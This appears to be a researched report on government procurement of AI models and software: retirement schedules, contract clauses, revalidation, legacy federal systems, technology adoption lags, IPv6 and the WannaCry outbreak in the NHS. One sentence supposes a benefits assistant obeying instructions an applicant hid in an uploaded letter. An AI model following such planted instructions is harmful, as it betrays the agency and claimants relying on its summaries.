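# Government procurement cycles, the spread of AI in the state, and AI models kept in use after support ends

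## How does a government buy software, and what does it mean to maintain an AI model?

Government procurement is the process public bodies use to buy goods and services from outside suppliers. For software, the procurement cycle runs from a budget request through a tender, an award and a security approval to a decision, some years later, to renew or replace the product. The rules are meant to keep competition open and leave a record that auditors can check, but they slow purchases. Governments also tend to keep what they buy, so many of them run legacy systems, which are old systems still in service that cost a lot to maintain, are hard to change or have lost their supplier's support.

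An artificial intelligence (AI) model can easily be withdrawn before a government purchase that depends on it has run its course. Microsoft, which sells models to US agencies through a separate government cloud called Azure Government, normally withdraws each one 18 months after its commercial launch. A legacy model is one that an agency keeps using after newer versions have replaced it, whether or not the vendor still supports it.

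### One purchase, step by step

A hypothetical US agency that pays disability benefits and wants an AI assistant to summarise case files would first need money. Congress approves most agency budgets one year at a time, so officials have to request funds well before they know which products will be on the market.

In Britain the problem is more the kind of funding departments get. The UK government's *State of digital government review* found that only 43 to 46% of departments' new digital spending in the 2020 and 2021 spending rounds went to day-to-day costs, compared with a public-sector benchmark of 78% from the research firm Gartner. The rest was capital, which is money for projects and assets, but most software is now sold by subscription, which is a day-to-day cost. Departments respond by rushing purchases at the end of the year and by hiring outside firms, whose fees are easier to book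 as capital.

Maintenance suffers most. In Civil Service World's *Legacy tech*, a Ministry of Justice official described a service for booking prison visits that the ministry built in 2014/15. Take-up reached 60% after launch, but then the funding ended, the service deteriorated and take-up fell. The UK government's *Performance review of digital spend* found that departments put short-term savings ahead of maintenance whenever money ran short. In May 2026 the think tank Re:State was still criticising governments of every party for investing too little in software, according to Think Digital Partners' *Public sector reform will stall without legacy IT overhaul* (2026).

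Once an agency expects a budget, it writes its requirement, the document that sets out what the software must do. British officials generally have to give full costs and requirements to win approval, though the UK government has conceded that these early assumptions can be irrelevant by the time a project delivers. This problem is worst for AI projects, which have few earlier cases to estimate from. Changing course can mean seeking approval again. When the programme to replace the emergency services' radio network lost its key supplier midway, it also lost its funding and had to make its business case again. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 11 of 16 major IT acquisitions had reset their cost, schedule or performance goals. Agencies blamed budget cuts, hiring freezes and late decisions about scope, among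 other things.

One solution is to specify the result and leave the method open. The White House budget office (OMB) encourages this in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo that binds most federal agencies but does not cover national security systems. If the benefits agency asks for "summaries that a caseworker would accept" instead of naming a particular model, its requirement still applies when the model changes.

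In the tender that follows, the agency publishes a solicitation and suppliers bid. US federal agencies do this under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which is being rewritten. George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) describes the rewrite as the most comprehensive in over 40 years. The rewrite is meant to speed up procurement, and agencies already apply the new text through "class deviations", formal departures from the standing rules, until the official rulemaking is completed. The first proposed rules came out in June 2026 and two more packages are due, according to the White House's *OMB Advances Revolutionary FAR Overhaul with Formal Publication of Regulatory Changes* (2026).

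OMB wants solicitations to guard against vendor lock-in, where switching suppliers becomes too expensive to consider. Incumbents have advantages that don't come from procurement rules, because they hold the agency's data in their own formats and staff already know their software. English councils buying software for children's social care choose among three main providers, which have little incentive to improve, according to the UK government. With AI, the vendor and the buyer also know different things. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a paper on software that flags students at risk, notes that the vendor knows the training data and what the model was built to optimise, while the institution knows its students. It attributes the problem to procurement rules made for goods and basic services, and says contracts keep the two kinds of knowledge separate. The paper also warns that small purchases,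 subscriptions and donations can bring AI features into an institution without any review.

Before the award, agencies must test the products on offer as far as practicable. After it, a losing bidder may protest. GAO hears many of these protests and must decide each one within 100 days. GAO (2025) told Congress that it met this deadline in every case in fiscal 2025. A timely protest normally puts the contract on hold until the decision, and an agency that cannot do without the service will often extend the old supplier's contract.

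Suppliers filed 1,688 bid protest cases with GAO in fiscal 2025, according to Jenner & Block's *Annual GAO Bid Protest Statistics*. GAO ruled on the merits of 380 and upheld 53, about 14%, and filings have fallen 39% since 2016. The 14% understates the protesters' success, since agencies sometimes back down before GAO rules. Congress still thought the problem serious enough to put a "loser pays" provision into the 2026 defence act. Three lawyers at Covington & Burling replied in Washington Technology's *Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows* (2025) that the figures show no wave of frivolous protests. Such lawyers represent contractors, but the numbers do support them. The statistics don't measure how fear of a protest affects what officials buy. An official who fears one has good reason to stick to rigid criteria and avoid an unfamiliar product that is hard to score against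 the others.

The next step is security authorisation, the formal decision that a system is safe enough for government data. Under the OMB memo, an agency official must grant it before any AI system goes into use. This favours suppliers the agency has already authorised, because a newcomer has to go through the process before it earns anything. Only after authorisation can the agency begin roll-out, which involves connecting the assistant to the case files and training the caseworkers. At this point the purchase budget runs out, and the agency has to rely on maintenance funding, if it requested any.

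Most large contracts then continue through options. An option allows the government to extend a contract on terms already agreed, but doesn't require it to. Alliant 2, a big IT contract of the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the US government, had a five-year base period and one five-year option, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Denies Pre-Award Protests Against GSA Alliant IT Contract Vehicle*. Exercising an option takes far less work than a new tender, and nobody has to defend a new choice of supplier. New rules can also start to apply to an old contract when an agency exercises an option. The OMB memo applies to any option exercised more than 180 days after 3 April 2025, which in practice means from October 2025.

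Finally, the agency renews or replaces the system. OMB asks it to decide in advance, where practicable, what would make it stop using an AI system, such as a rise in cost or a drop in performance. Few public bodies are well placed to notice such changes. In Britain, only 28% of digital leaders thought they had the skills to track supplier performance, and actual spending with managed service providers ran more than 50% over contract value in 2023, partly because of changes in scope. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) points out that GSA's new AI clause, in force since 19 October 2026, requires the contractor to delete government data at the end of the contract, including any model weights it tuned for the agency, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. An agency that forgets to do so has to start from scratch with the next supplier.

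### The model as a product

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and most office assistants, is a file or set of files that holds billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. After release, the weights normally do not change, however many people use the model. A separate program, the runtime, loads the weights, uses them to process the user's text and returns an answer.

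Microsoft promises that a generally available model in Azure Government has fixed weights, and that security patches to the runtime do not affect its outputs. Vendors release models in versions and often put a date in each version's name. For example, the last eight digits of Anthropic's "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929" stand for 29 September 2025. The benefits agency can use the dated name to check that the model it tested is the one now reading its case files, which it could not do from the brand name alone.

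Where a model's weights are stored determines who can withdraw it. A hosted model runs on a vendor's or cloud company's machines, and the agency uses it over a network. The vendor can end access on a retirement date it chooses. On Microsoft's service, every request after that date returns an error code. The vendor can also replace the model with another. When one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was retired on 31 March 2026, Microsoft automatically moved some government deployments to GPT-4.1.

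A locally held model runs on the agency's or its contractor's machines until somebody removes it. Most such models are open-weight. According to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), GSA's AI clause defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters are public but whose training code and data are not. If the developer stops publishing the model, the agency's copy will work as before.

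Many agencies buy from a contractor that builds its product on another company's hosted model, so neither the agency nor the contractor controls when the model is retired. GSA's final clause allows for this. When a third party controls the retirement, the contractor has five business days to pass on the notice and must make best efforts to arrange access to the successor. An early draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), had no such exception and made the contractor responsible for its providers.

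### What "support" covers

Support for ordinary software comes as a bundle. West Texas A&M's *SA-22 Unsupported System Components*, a university security policy, lists software patches, firmware updates, replacement parts and maintenance contracts, and the university's system owners must replace components that no longer get them. Support for an AI model consists of four separate services, any of which can end while the others continue.

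Continued availability means only that the model still produces output. A hosted model's availability depends on the vendor, while a locally held model stays available as long as someone has its files and a machine that can run them.

Security fixes apply to the software around the model, including the runtime, the operating system and the web page where caseworkers type. The host applies these fixes for a hosted model. For a local copy, the agency or its contractor is responsible for them, and if they neglect the work, the assistant will keep producing normal summaries on a server with a known vulnerability.

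If the assistant invents dates of diagnosis, or obeys instructions that an applicant has hidden in an uploaded letter, a runtime patch will not fix it, because the fault lies in what the model learned. The weights of a released version stay fixed, so the vendor's improvements generally go into the next version. A vendor can therefore keep a model running without improving its behaviour. In Microsoft's "legacy" stage, for example, the model still runs and customers can still set up new deployments, although better models are already available.

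The remaining service is fresh testing, or checking the model again as the work around it changes and as people discover new ways for models to fail. A vendor tests a model before release but may later focus on newer products. Testing tools can also be shut down. Zava notes that OpenAI scheduled its Evals dashboard, a service for testing models, to shut down on 30 November 2026, and so advises buyers to check the retirement dates of their testing tools as well as their models.

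An unsupported model, in this sense, is a legacy model that nobody fixes, monitors or tests any longer. Locally held models are more likely to be unsupported because no vendor will ever switch them off. But a hosted model can also go untested for months while it stays available and its servers get every patch.

### Why a patch is not enough

When an ordinary program calculates a benefit wrongly, a programmer can usually find the faulty lines, rewrite them and check that the rest still works. The repair sometimes breaks something else, but other people can see exactly what was changed. When a language model invents a date, there is no faulty line to rewrite, because its behaviour comes from all its weights together. Nobody can yet reliably change one behaviour without affecting others.

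An agency that finds a fault in a model has a few options, none of them quite a patch. It can change the instructions sent to the model with each request, or filter the answers. This is quick and leaves the weights unchanged, but it tends to suppress the fault without removing it. Somebody can train the model further, which produces new weights and may change behaviour that nobody was checking. Or the agency can move to a newer version, which is a different model with different strengths and faults. Each option changes how the system behaves, so each calls for retesting. Revalidation means testing the system again after the model inside it has changed, but the case for a retest is much the same when only the instructions or filter have changed.

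Banks have thought about this for longer than most. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2011, three US regulators describe validation as checking whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie. Validation generally happens before first use, and its frequency afterward depends partly on how often and how much the model changes. It also covers vendors' models, even when the vendor keeps the code and data secret. The regulators recommend continuing to monitor a model that has not changed, because clients and markets change around it. The benefits assistant would be in the same position if Congress amended the eligibility rules. The guidance expressly excludes generative AI as too new and fast-moving, so it provides a concept of validation but no standard for language models.

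Federal buyers now have parts of a standard for testing AI systems. OMB requires contracts that let agencies evaluate an AI system regularly, for example every quarter, with test data that the vendor cannot see and that resemble the real work as closely as possible. Under the GSA clause, a contractor must use reasonable efforts to give the agency the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days before a major version change and 15 days before a minor one. The test period for minor versions suggests that GSA has little confidence that small changes will have small effects.

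Its terms leave contractors some leeway. "Reasonable efforts" is not a guarantee, and the final text asks only for best efforts to provide tools for the government to run its own benchmarks, which the early draft said contractors "must provide." Time to evaluate a model is also of little use to an agency that has no tests to run. As Zava writes, "Without your own suite, an evaluation window is just a countdown." For the benefits agency, a suite would be a few hundred old case files with summaries that experienced caseworkers have approved, kept away from the vendor and ready before the notice arrives.

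Some researchers want contracts to give the buyer a say over changes to the model. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) proposes contract terms that include approval of model updates and guarantees of stable behaviour for critical functions. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that cities should buy models as infrastructure, with version records, periodic reviews and agreed triggers for taking them out of service. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) compares a hypothetical AI purchase with a conventional software purchase under the Pentagon's software buying rules, and finds that the rules cover AI-specific needs unevenly.

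OMB encourages agencies to require vendors to roll back to the previous version of a model if a new one falls short. If the vendor hosts the model, the agency can refuse an update this way only until the previous version is retired. An agency that holds the model locally can keep using the old version indefinitely, but it takes on all the testing and repair that a vendor would otherwise have shared.

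## How long does a government purchase take, and how long does the system stay in use?

Published figures for how long a government purchase takes range from less than a day to almost two years, largely because they have different starting points. Most official statistics cover the time from the published solicitation to the signed contract. They leave out the months of planning and budgeting beforehand, and the security authorisation and roll-out afterwards.

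### From tender to award

The best recent American data cover the Department of Defense. GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024) analysed about 235,000 awards worth more than $250,000 each, from fiscal 2019 to 2022, and counted the days from solicitation to signature. The median fell from 41 days to 32 over the period. The median for information technology was 25 days.

Those numbers are low because 78% of the awards were orders under existing contracts. An order took a median of 21 days, since the supplier and main terms were already set. At the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies in bulk and issues many orders automatically, the median was under one day. A new standalone contract took 97 days, and a new umbrella contract, under which agencies later place orders, took 179. So the 25 days for an IT purchase often leave out the roughly six months it took to set up the umbrella contract.

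Big purchases are also getting slower, while small ones are getting faster. The median time for awards of $50 million or more rose from 185 days in fiscal 2019 to 255 in fiscal 2022, and the median for umbrella contracts of that size reached 300 days.

Marine Corps Installations West's *Procurement Administrative Lead Time*, a guide for officials at Marine bases, gives some idea of the planning time. Its time limits start earlier, when the contracting office accepts a finished purchase request. It allows 30 days for purchases under $250,000, 150 days for services worth up to $7 million and a full year for anything over $50 million. These are guidelines for planning work, not measurements, and they don't include the time officials spend writing the request.

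The figure of almost two years comes from an old report, GAO (1995), which found that federal IT contracts under $250,000 took an average of 158 days to award and those of $25 million or more took 669. Comparing these averages with the recent medians would exaggerate how much faster buying has become, because a few very slow purchases can raise an average a lot and some of the purchases GAO studied needed GSA's approval first.

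Open Contracting Partnership's *The UK Procurement Act one year on* (2026) reports that notices under Britain's new Procurement Act collect, for the first time, the data needed to calculate how long a public body takes from identifying a need to signing a contract. Until those data build up, the available estimate comes from Tracker Intelligence, a company that sells tender information. Its *How Long Does It Take to Award a Tender?* gives a typical range of 30 to more than 90 days, with wide variation even within one organisation.

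The bottom of that range looks too fast for an ordinary tender. According to guidance on the Procurement Portal, bidders must normally get at least 25 days if the tender is electronic and the buyer publishes every document at once, and up to 35 days otherwise. The buyer must then wait eight working days before signing so that losing bidders can object. Even with the 25-day minimum, that adds up to about five weeks, not counting the time needed to evaluate bids. Urgent purchases need only 10 days for bids, which may explain some of the fastest purchases.

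The European Commission (2025) divides an EU purchase into preparation, bidding and evaluation. It compared 2006–2010 with 2017–2024, before and after a 2014 reform meant to simplify buying. The median bidding window shrank from 48 days to 30 because the reform cut the legal minimum. In open procedures, which let any supplier bid and account for 82% of purchases, the median evaluation time, from bid deadline to award, rose from 53 days to 59. Adding the two recent medians gives about 90 days from tender to award, not counting litigation. The Commission has no comparable measurement for preparation, though 53% of the authorities surveyed about one-off purchases called it the most burdensome stage.

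EU auditors found a much bigger slowdown. *The Future of Public Procurement*, from the European Institute of Public Administration (EIPA), gives their figures as 62.5 days in 2011 and 96.4 in 2021. Berger (2024), the auditor in charge, calls this the "decision making period" in the slides *Public procurement*, which seems to be the same stage the Commission calls evaluation. The Commission's average for that stage rose from 58 days to 62. The Commission was evaluating its own legislation, so it had some reason to prefer the smaller increase. However, its figures average over several years, while 2021 was a pandemic year and may have been unusual. The underlying data are also poor. The European Court of Auditors (2023) found that about 30% of contracts in the EU's tender database had no value recorded. By either set of figures, the reform did not make authorities quicker at choosing a winner.

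### How long the contract runs

According to the Commission, framework agreements, the European version of umbrella contracts, last 33.7 months on average. This is slightly longer than before the reform, and in ten member states the average is above 36 months. Microsoft normally keeps a model available in its US government cloud for 18 months, so a European agency that bought an AI assistant through an average framework could expect its first model to become unavailable about halfway through the agreement.

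Frameworks' share of EU procurement by value rose from 17% to 37% between the two periods. In Britain, the National Audit Office, using data from the procurement data company Tussell, found that the share of central government contracts awarded through frameworks rose from 43% in 2018/19 to 72% in 2021/22. US agencies moved in the same direction in fiscal 2025, making fewer new awards and spending more through established contracts, according to Bloomberg Government's *IT Buying Consolidation Slows Use of Governmentwide Contracts* (2026). American umbrella contracts can also run much longer than the European average. GSA's Alliant 2 lasts ten years if the government takes up its option.

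This leaves the choice of suppliers fixed for years. In 14 EU member states, more than half of framework agreements have only one supplier.

Changing a contract partway through is possible but awkward. Public bodies in the EU have modified about 11% of their contracts since the reform. A large French company told the Commission that buyers often avoid changing a technical specification because they fear having to run the tender again. A Danish competition authority study suggests that more than a quarter of contracts are cancelled because the buyer could not lawfully modify them. That share seems surprisingly high, but it fits with complaints from procurement experts in other member states.

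### How old the systems get

Agencies usually keep using a system after its contract ends. They renew the contract or hire another firm to maintain the same software, and after several such contracts the software can be older than the people running it.

For *Information Technology* (2025), GAO asked 24 large federal agencies to each name the three legacy systems that most needed modernising, and received 69 in total. It scored each system on 16 attributes, including age, vendor support, programming language, security risk and running cost, and picked out the 11 with the highest scores. GAO withheld the systems' names to avoid giving attackers a list of targets. Kevin Walsh, the GAO director responsible for the study, said the systems do things like process taxes, handle biometrics and control dams.

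| Agency | Age in years | Hardware and software still supported? | Outdated programming language? | Planned completion of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 60 | Yes | Yes | No plan |
| Treasury | 59 | Yes | Yes | Milestones incomplete |
| Health and Human Services | 55 | Yes | Yes | Milestones incomplete |
| Treasury | 51 | Yes | Yes | Milestones incomplete |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 51 | No | No | December 2028 |
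| Agriculture | 41 | Yes | Yes | 2031 |
| Transportation | 31 | No | Yes | 2030 |
| Commerce | 30 | Unknown | No | Milestones incomplete |
| Homeland Security | 30 | No | No | September 2026 |
| Energy | 25 | Yes | Yes | No plan |
| Interior | 23 | No | Yes | August 2027 |

The systems have a median age of 41 years. Eight use outdated languages, four run on unsupported hardware or software, and seven have known security vulnerabilities. Fixing the vulnerabilities in the Environmental Protection Agency's system would require replacing the system.

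The study shows how long a federal system can stay in use when nobody manages to replace it, but it doesn't give an average. The agencies nominated their worst cases and GAO chose the worst of those, with age counting towards the score, so 41 years is not a reliable guide to how long federal systems normally last.

Two other sources come closer to describing a whole population of systems. In 2023 a shutdown of US airspace led the Federal Aviation Administration to assess its 138 air traffic control systems. It rated 37% of them unsustainable, for reasons such as a lack of spare parts, and 105 either unsustainable or potentially unsustainable. GAO reviewed this assessment in 2024. Claims Journal's *GAO Study IDs Critical Risks in Aging U.S. Air Traffic Control Systems* reports that, of the 17 systems that were most critical and most at risk, 13 were more than 20 years old and four were more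 than 30. None had a replacement due before 2030, and four had no completion date for their replacement.

The UK government estimated in January 2025 that 28% of systems in central government departments were legacy technology, with individual organisations ranging from 10% to 60%. The estimate comes from a survey in which about 15% of respondents could not quantify their legacy systems, and there is no complete register to check it against. The trend is even less certain. The summary of the government's review compares the 28% with 26% in 2023, but the main text says the number of legacy systems has grown by 26% since 2023, so one of these figures may be a mistake. Among the smaller set of systems that the government assesses each year, 22% had the highest risk rating.

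### Is an old system a bad system?

A program that has paid benefits correctly since 1975 has in a sense been tested for longer than any replacement could be. Walsh said in GAO's podcast interview *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025) that he was partly "okay with" the government having old technology and did not want it to buy the newest and flashiest technology.

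GAO's data support the view that age alone doesn't make a system a problem. Five of the six systems more than 40 years old still run on supported hardware and software. Of the five younger systems, only the Energy Department's certainly does. Eleven systems chosen for their problems can't establish a general pattern, but this one has a plausible explanation. Mainframe makers have tended to support old programs for decades, while ordinary servers and their operating systems lose support much sooner. Britain's official definition of legacy systems leaves out age and uses criteria such as supplier support, cost and risk.

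The very old systems have a different weakness, a shortage of people who can maintain them. Five of those six depend on outdated languages, and fewer programmers each year know COBOL or assembly code, the languages of both Treasury systems. This shortage raises maintenance costs. The UK government found that maintaining a legacy system often costs three to four times as much as maintaining a modern equivalent, and gave the tax authority's COBOL maintenance contracts as its example. If the few remaining programmers retire, nobody will be able to repair these systems, including those that have never failed.

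Walsh partly accepts the argument that old systems are safer because hackers don't understand them. The floppy disks the Pentagon once used in a backup for its nuclear systems, for example, would have been hard to hack. But a hostile state has time to study obsolete technology, and an attacker who gets into a network can often move from one system to the next. Eight of the 11 systems on GAO's list can't support "zero trust", a security approach that checks every user at every step and that agencies must adopt by 2033.

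There is little evidence on whether old systems fail more often than new ones. NHS England had 123 outages in 2024, and the technology chief of one British department called stability the biggest problem with legacy systems. But the government does not record outages by the age of the system that failed, and new systems fail too. The stronger arguments against old systems are cost, security and the difficulty of changing them when the law changes.

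### Why replacements stall

Agencies have known about most of these problems for years. GAO published a similar list of ten critical systems in 2019, and four of the 11 systems in the 2025 study had come up in that earlier review. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernising three of the ten, at the Small Business Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Defense, according to FedScoop's *The GAO flagged 10 'critical' legacy IT systems* (2025). Agencies expected to finish another four within a few years and two in five years or more, and Homeland Security had no date for the last.

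Suppose the benefits agency from the previous section wanted to replace the 50-year-old program that calculates its payments. It would first have to find out what the program does. Congress has changed the eligibility rules many times since the 1970s, and programmers changed the code each time. Some of those changes aren't in any manual. One line might round a payment down because of a court case that everybody has forgotten. Walsh points out that the staff who knew how to maintain such systems have often retired. Hiring contractors helps only for a while, because they take their knowledge with them when they leave. In Britain, 55% of public spending on digital technology and data goes to contractors, consultants and outside service providers, and less than 20% goes to permanent staff. If the new team misses a rule, a claimant who gets the wrong amount will probably be the first to notice.

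The program also exchanges data with other systems. It might take wage records from the tax authority and send payment files to the Treasury, through connections built specially for each pair. The UK government found such one-off connections throughout the public sector. Its tax authority's COBOL systems need extra software to share data by modern methods, and staff who handle Pension Credit have to retype online applications into several legacy systems. Replacing one program therefore means changing everything connected to it, often with help from other agencies that have their own priorities. Think Digital Partners noted that these connections also make it harder to add AI tools.

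The agency would have to run the old and new programs together for a time, because payments cannot stop while it tests the replacement. This period tends to drag on. Walsh warned of ending up with two systems to maintain, and for that reason GAO expects every modernisation plan to explain what will happen to the old one. Only three of the 11 systems had a plan that fully explained this. Seven of the other eight already had modernisation work under way.

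US agencies typically spend about 80% of the government's $100 billion annual budget for IT and cybersecurity on running and maintaining existing systems. Private companies also spend much of their technology budgets on upkeep. The UK government found that bodies such as the Department for Work and Pensions and NHS England spend as much as 70 to 85% of theirs this way, compared with 67 to 70% for private companies in heavily regulated industries and close to 60% for even the best digital companies. The benefits agency can't take much from upkeep to pay for the replacement, because the old program still has to send out this month's payments. It saves money only after it has switched the old program off.

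Congress tried to deal with this in 2017 by setting up a separate pot of money, the Technology Modernization Fund. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) found that by June 2025 the fund had put about $1.03 billion into 68 projects. That total, spread over seven and a half years, is about 1% of what agencies spend on IT in a single year. Twenty-four of the projects are expected to save a total of $1.06 billion. So far 11 projects have saved $13.5 million in total, which is a poor return, though many are expected to produce savings later and some were not meant to save money.

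Agencies don't always spend replacement budgets on replacement, either. Half of the respondents in the British survey said managers frequently moved money meant for fixing legacy systems to other uses. The agency that licenses drivers and vehicles, for example, had to divert funds to a new policy on electric vehicles, which delayed its modernisation work. The government also found that 28% of its highest-risk legacy systems had no funding for repairs.

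Ministers have little reason to resist this, because a replacement often takes longer than their time in office. The Agriculture Department's system is due for completion in 2031, after the next US presidential election, and Health and Human Services expects to need about another decade for its system on the 2019 list. Whoever starts such a project has to fund it and takes the blame for early delays, while a successor gets the working system. Officials have little incentive either. The UK government's review concluded that public sector leaders are not paid, promoted or valued for making services more reliable or reducing risk.

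The effect of political turnover is hard to separate from the effects of funding problems and lost knowledge, since the same projects usually suffer from all three. But OMB's record shows how easily replacing legacy systems can stop being a priority. In 2016 OMB had draft guidance on how agencies should identify and replace these systems, and GAO recommended that it direct them to do so. The presidency has changed hands three times since then, and OMB has never finalised the guidance. In 2025 GAO asked Congress to consider requiring agencies by law to produce replacement plans, but as of February 2026 Congress had not acted.

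## How far behind business was government with earlier technologies?

Governments often adopt new technology late, as might be expected of organizations that keep their systems for decades, but how late depends on what counts as adoption. In 2012 the US government was ahead of American companies and universities in moving to a new internet standard, but in 2025 it missed its own deadline for finishing the move.

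The adoption lag is the time between a technology's commercial release and its use in government. "Use" can mean first use, when one office of the benefits agency tries an AI assistant on a few case files; common use, when most caseworkers have the assistant; or intensive use, when they put most of their files through it. An agency might reach first use within a year and need another ten to reach intensive use. A minister and a critic can therefore both quote accurate figures and still disagree about whether the agency is behind.

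### Late adoption and light use

Counting a technology's adopters over time usually gives an S-shaped curve. A few pioneers start, adoption speeds up as others copy them, and then it slows down because few people are left to convert. *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* associates this pattern with the economist Griliches (1957). The standard formula is the logistic function:

share of adopters at time *t* = *K* / (1 + e^(−*b*(*t* − *m*)))

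Here *K* is the share that will ever adopt, *m* is the date when half of that share has adopted, and *b* sets the speed of adoption.

If the only difference were that government adopted later than business, its curve would have the same *K* and *b* but a later *m*. Suppose everybody adopts eventually, *b* is 1 per year and government runs two years behind. When 50% of businesses have adopted, 12% of agencies have. A year later the figures are 73% and 27%, and two years after that they are 95% and 73%. The lag is two years throughout, but the gap grows from 38 percentage points to 46 and then shrinks to 22. A survey on a single date measures only the gap, so it can't show how many years behind agencies are.

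Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, also found that technologies no longer follow the S-shaped logistic curve when the measure includes how intensively people use them. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) treats each country's curve as a common curve, shifted sideways when the technology arrived late and downward when people use it less, for example because of barriers to adoption. This distinction is useful for government because an agency that is only late will catch up in time, while one that uses a technology lightly may stay behind for as long as the barriers last.

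Economists have measured these lags mostly between countries. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, and that the lag was shorter for newer technologies. *How do new technologies diffuse* covered 31 technologies, including newer digital ones, and found an average lag of 41 years. It also found that developing economies used technologies about half as intensively as advanced economies did.

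These figures measure lags from invention, not commercial release, and cover whole countries, so they don't show how far a ministry trails a bank. They do suggest that adoption lags have been getting shorter, which makes differences in intensity of use more important. *Technology Diffusion* (2022) argues that recording only whether a country has a technology is mainly informative for the period up to about 1900.

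### The new internet addresses

Every device on the internet needs a numerical address. IPv4, which dates from 1983, has about 4.3 billion addresses, which is too few. Its successor, IPv6, has more than anyone is likely to need. The two are incompatible, so most organisations run both for a time and then drop IPv4.

The US government has been trying to switch to IPv6 since 2005. An OMB memo, *Completing the Transition to Internet Protocol Version 6 (IPv6)* (Vought, 2020), listed the earlier deadlines and added new ones. *Graded on a curve* (Route Fifty, 2012) reported the results on the 2012 deadline, and *If Not Now, When?* (HSToday) described the situation after the most recent deadline.

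| Year set | What agencies had to do | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Enable IPv6 on their main internal networks | June 2008 | Most had no plan for public services afterwards |
| 2010 | Enable it on public websites, email and similar services | September 2012 | 16% of .gov domains finished, 37% in progress, 47% not started |
| 2010 | Enable it on internal programs that connect to public servers | September 2014 | OMB was still telling late agencies to finish in 2020 |
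| 2020 | Run 80% of networked equipment on IPv6 alone | September 2025 | No agency had announced success by October 2025 |

The US government was doing better than almost everyone else, even though its 2012 result looks like a failure. The Internet Society (2012), which promotes internet standards, noted that agencies were well ahead of industry and universities, although they had no extra money and had to modify existing contracts. An Akamai manager told Route Fifty that public-sector customers were the first to move to the company's IPv6 platform, and that agencies had pressed vendors, including Akamai, to reveal their plans. Akamai was selling to these agencies and had reason to flatter them, but Vought's memo also credits the federal programme with encouraging commercial development.

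The comparison with industry is rough. It comes from a monitor run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US standards agency, that checks whether websites, email and domain name servers (the internet's address directory) work over IPv6. NIST's *Estimating IPv6 & DNSSEC External Service Deployment Status* explains that its industry list is built from the Fortune 1000 and the most visited American sites, while its university list began with colleges that play top-division sports, so neither is a random sample. The count also took place just before a federal deadline, when agencies were rushing to finish.

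By January 2020 the government's progress in the transition varied widely by service. Nextgov's *OMB to Agencies* (2020) reports that NIST put federal adoption at 80–85% for domain name servers, 45–50% for email and about 25% for websites.

Much of the later progress came from suppliers' default settings. IPinfo's *The State of IPv6 Across US Government* found IPv6 on 20.4% of 13,338 .gov domains, including state and county ones, and on 27.1% of those it classed as mainly federal. Cloudflare, which sits between websites and their visitors, served 70.8% of the domains that had IPv6, because it turns the standard on by default. The military used such services less and had IPv6 on only seven of the 160 domains IPinfo tracked. It had started early, in about 2003, but GAO's *Internet Protocol Version 6* (2020) found that the Pentagon ended that effort over security risks and a shortage of trained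 staff, and then abandoned a second attempt soon after the 2010 memo.

Procurement explains only part of this record. Computerwoche's *The sorry state of federal IPv6 support* reported that some carriers on Networx, a telecoms contract that agencies had to use, did not offer adequate IPv6 services. But since December 2009, federal purchasing rules have required new networked equipment to support IPv6 unless an agency's chief information officer grants a waiver. Agencies therefore replaced much of their equipment under these rules and could have turned on IPv6 as they did so.

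The HSToday article is by a former co-chair of the federal IPv6 task force, who blames old systems, tight budgets, scarce skills, incomplete products, a cautious culture and the lack of any penalty for missing a deadline. Some agencies found that equipment sold as IPv6-capable could carry the traffic, but their security and monitoring tools still depended on IPv4. The author helped design the policy and still defends its timetable, so the assessment is hardly neutral. But most of those problems would remain even if agencies could buy equipment immediately.

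### Old Windows in the health service

Some government technology falls behind because nobody updates it after the purchase. Microsoft released Windows XP in 2001 and ended normal support for it in 2014. The British government arranged temporary security help until April 2015 and told NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other health services in England, that they needed "robust plans" to move off XP. In May 2017 about 5% of NHS computers and medical equipment still ran XP, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017).

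On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry spread to more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. It was ransomware, which locks a computer and demands payment to unlock it. It exploited a weakness in Windows file sharing, so it could spread between computers without anybody opening an attachment.

The attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 trusts. It locked 34 of them out of devices, and the other 46 had problems such as losing access to shared records or shutting down email as a precaution. It also infected 595 GP practices. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the full number at about 19,500. Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. NHS bodies reported no harm to patients, and the government said none of them paid the ransom. That evening, a security researcher found a "kill switch" that stopped the program from locking more machines.

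Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, though people often blame Windows XP for the damage. Microsoft had issued a patch in March 2017, and NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had told trusts on 17 March and again on 28 April to install it. The infected trusts hadn't followed this instruction. They could also have protected themselves by managing their firewalls properly.

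Nobody at the centre knew which trusts had acted, because the Department of Health had no formal way to check. NHS Digital had inspected the cyber-security of 88 trusts before the attack and failed all of them, but it had no power to make them fix anything. The auditors found no clear link between infection and the quality of a trust's leadership. Infected trusts tended to be larger, and some trusts told the auditors that mergers had left them maintaining many versions of Windows.

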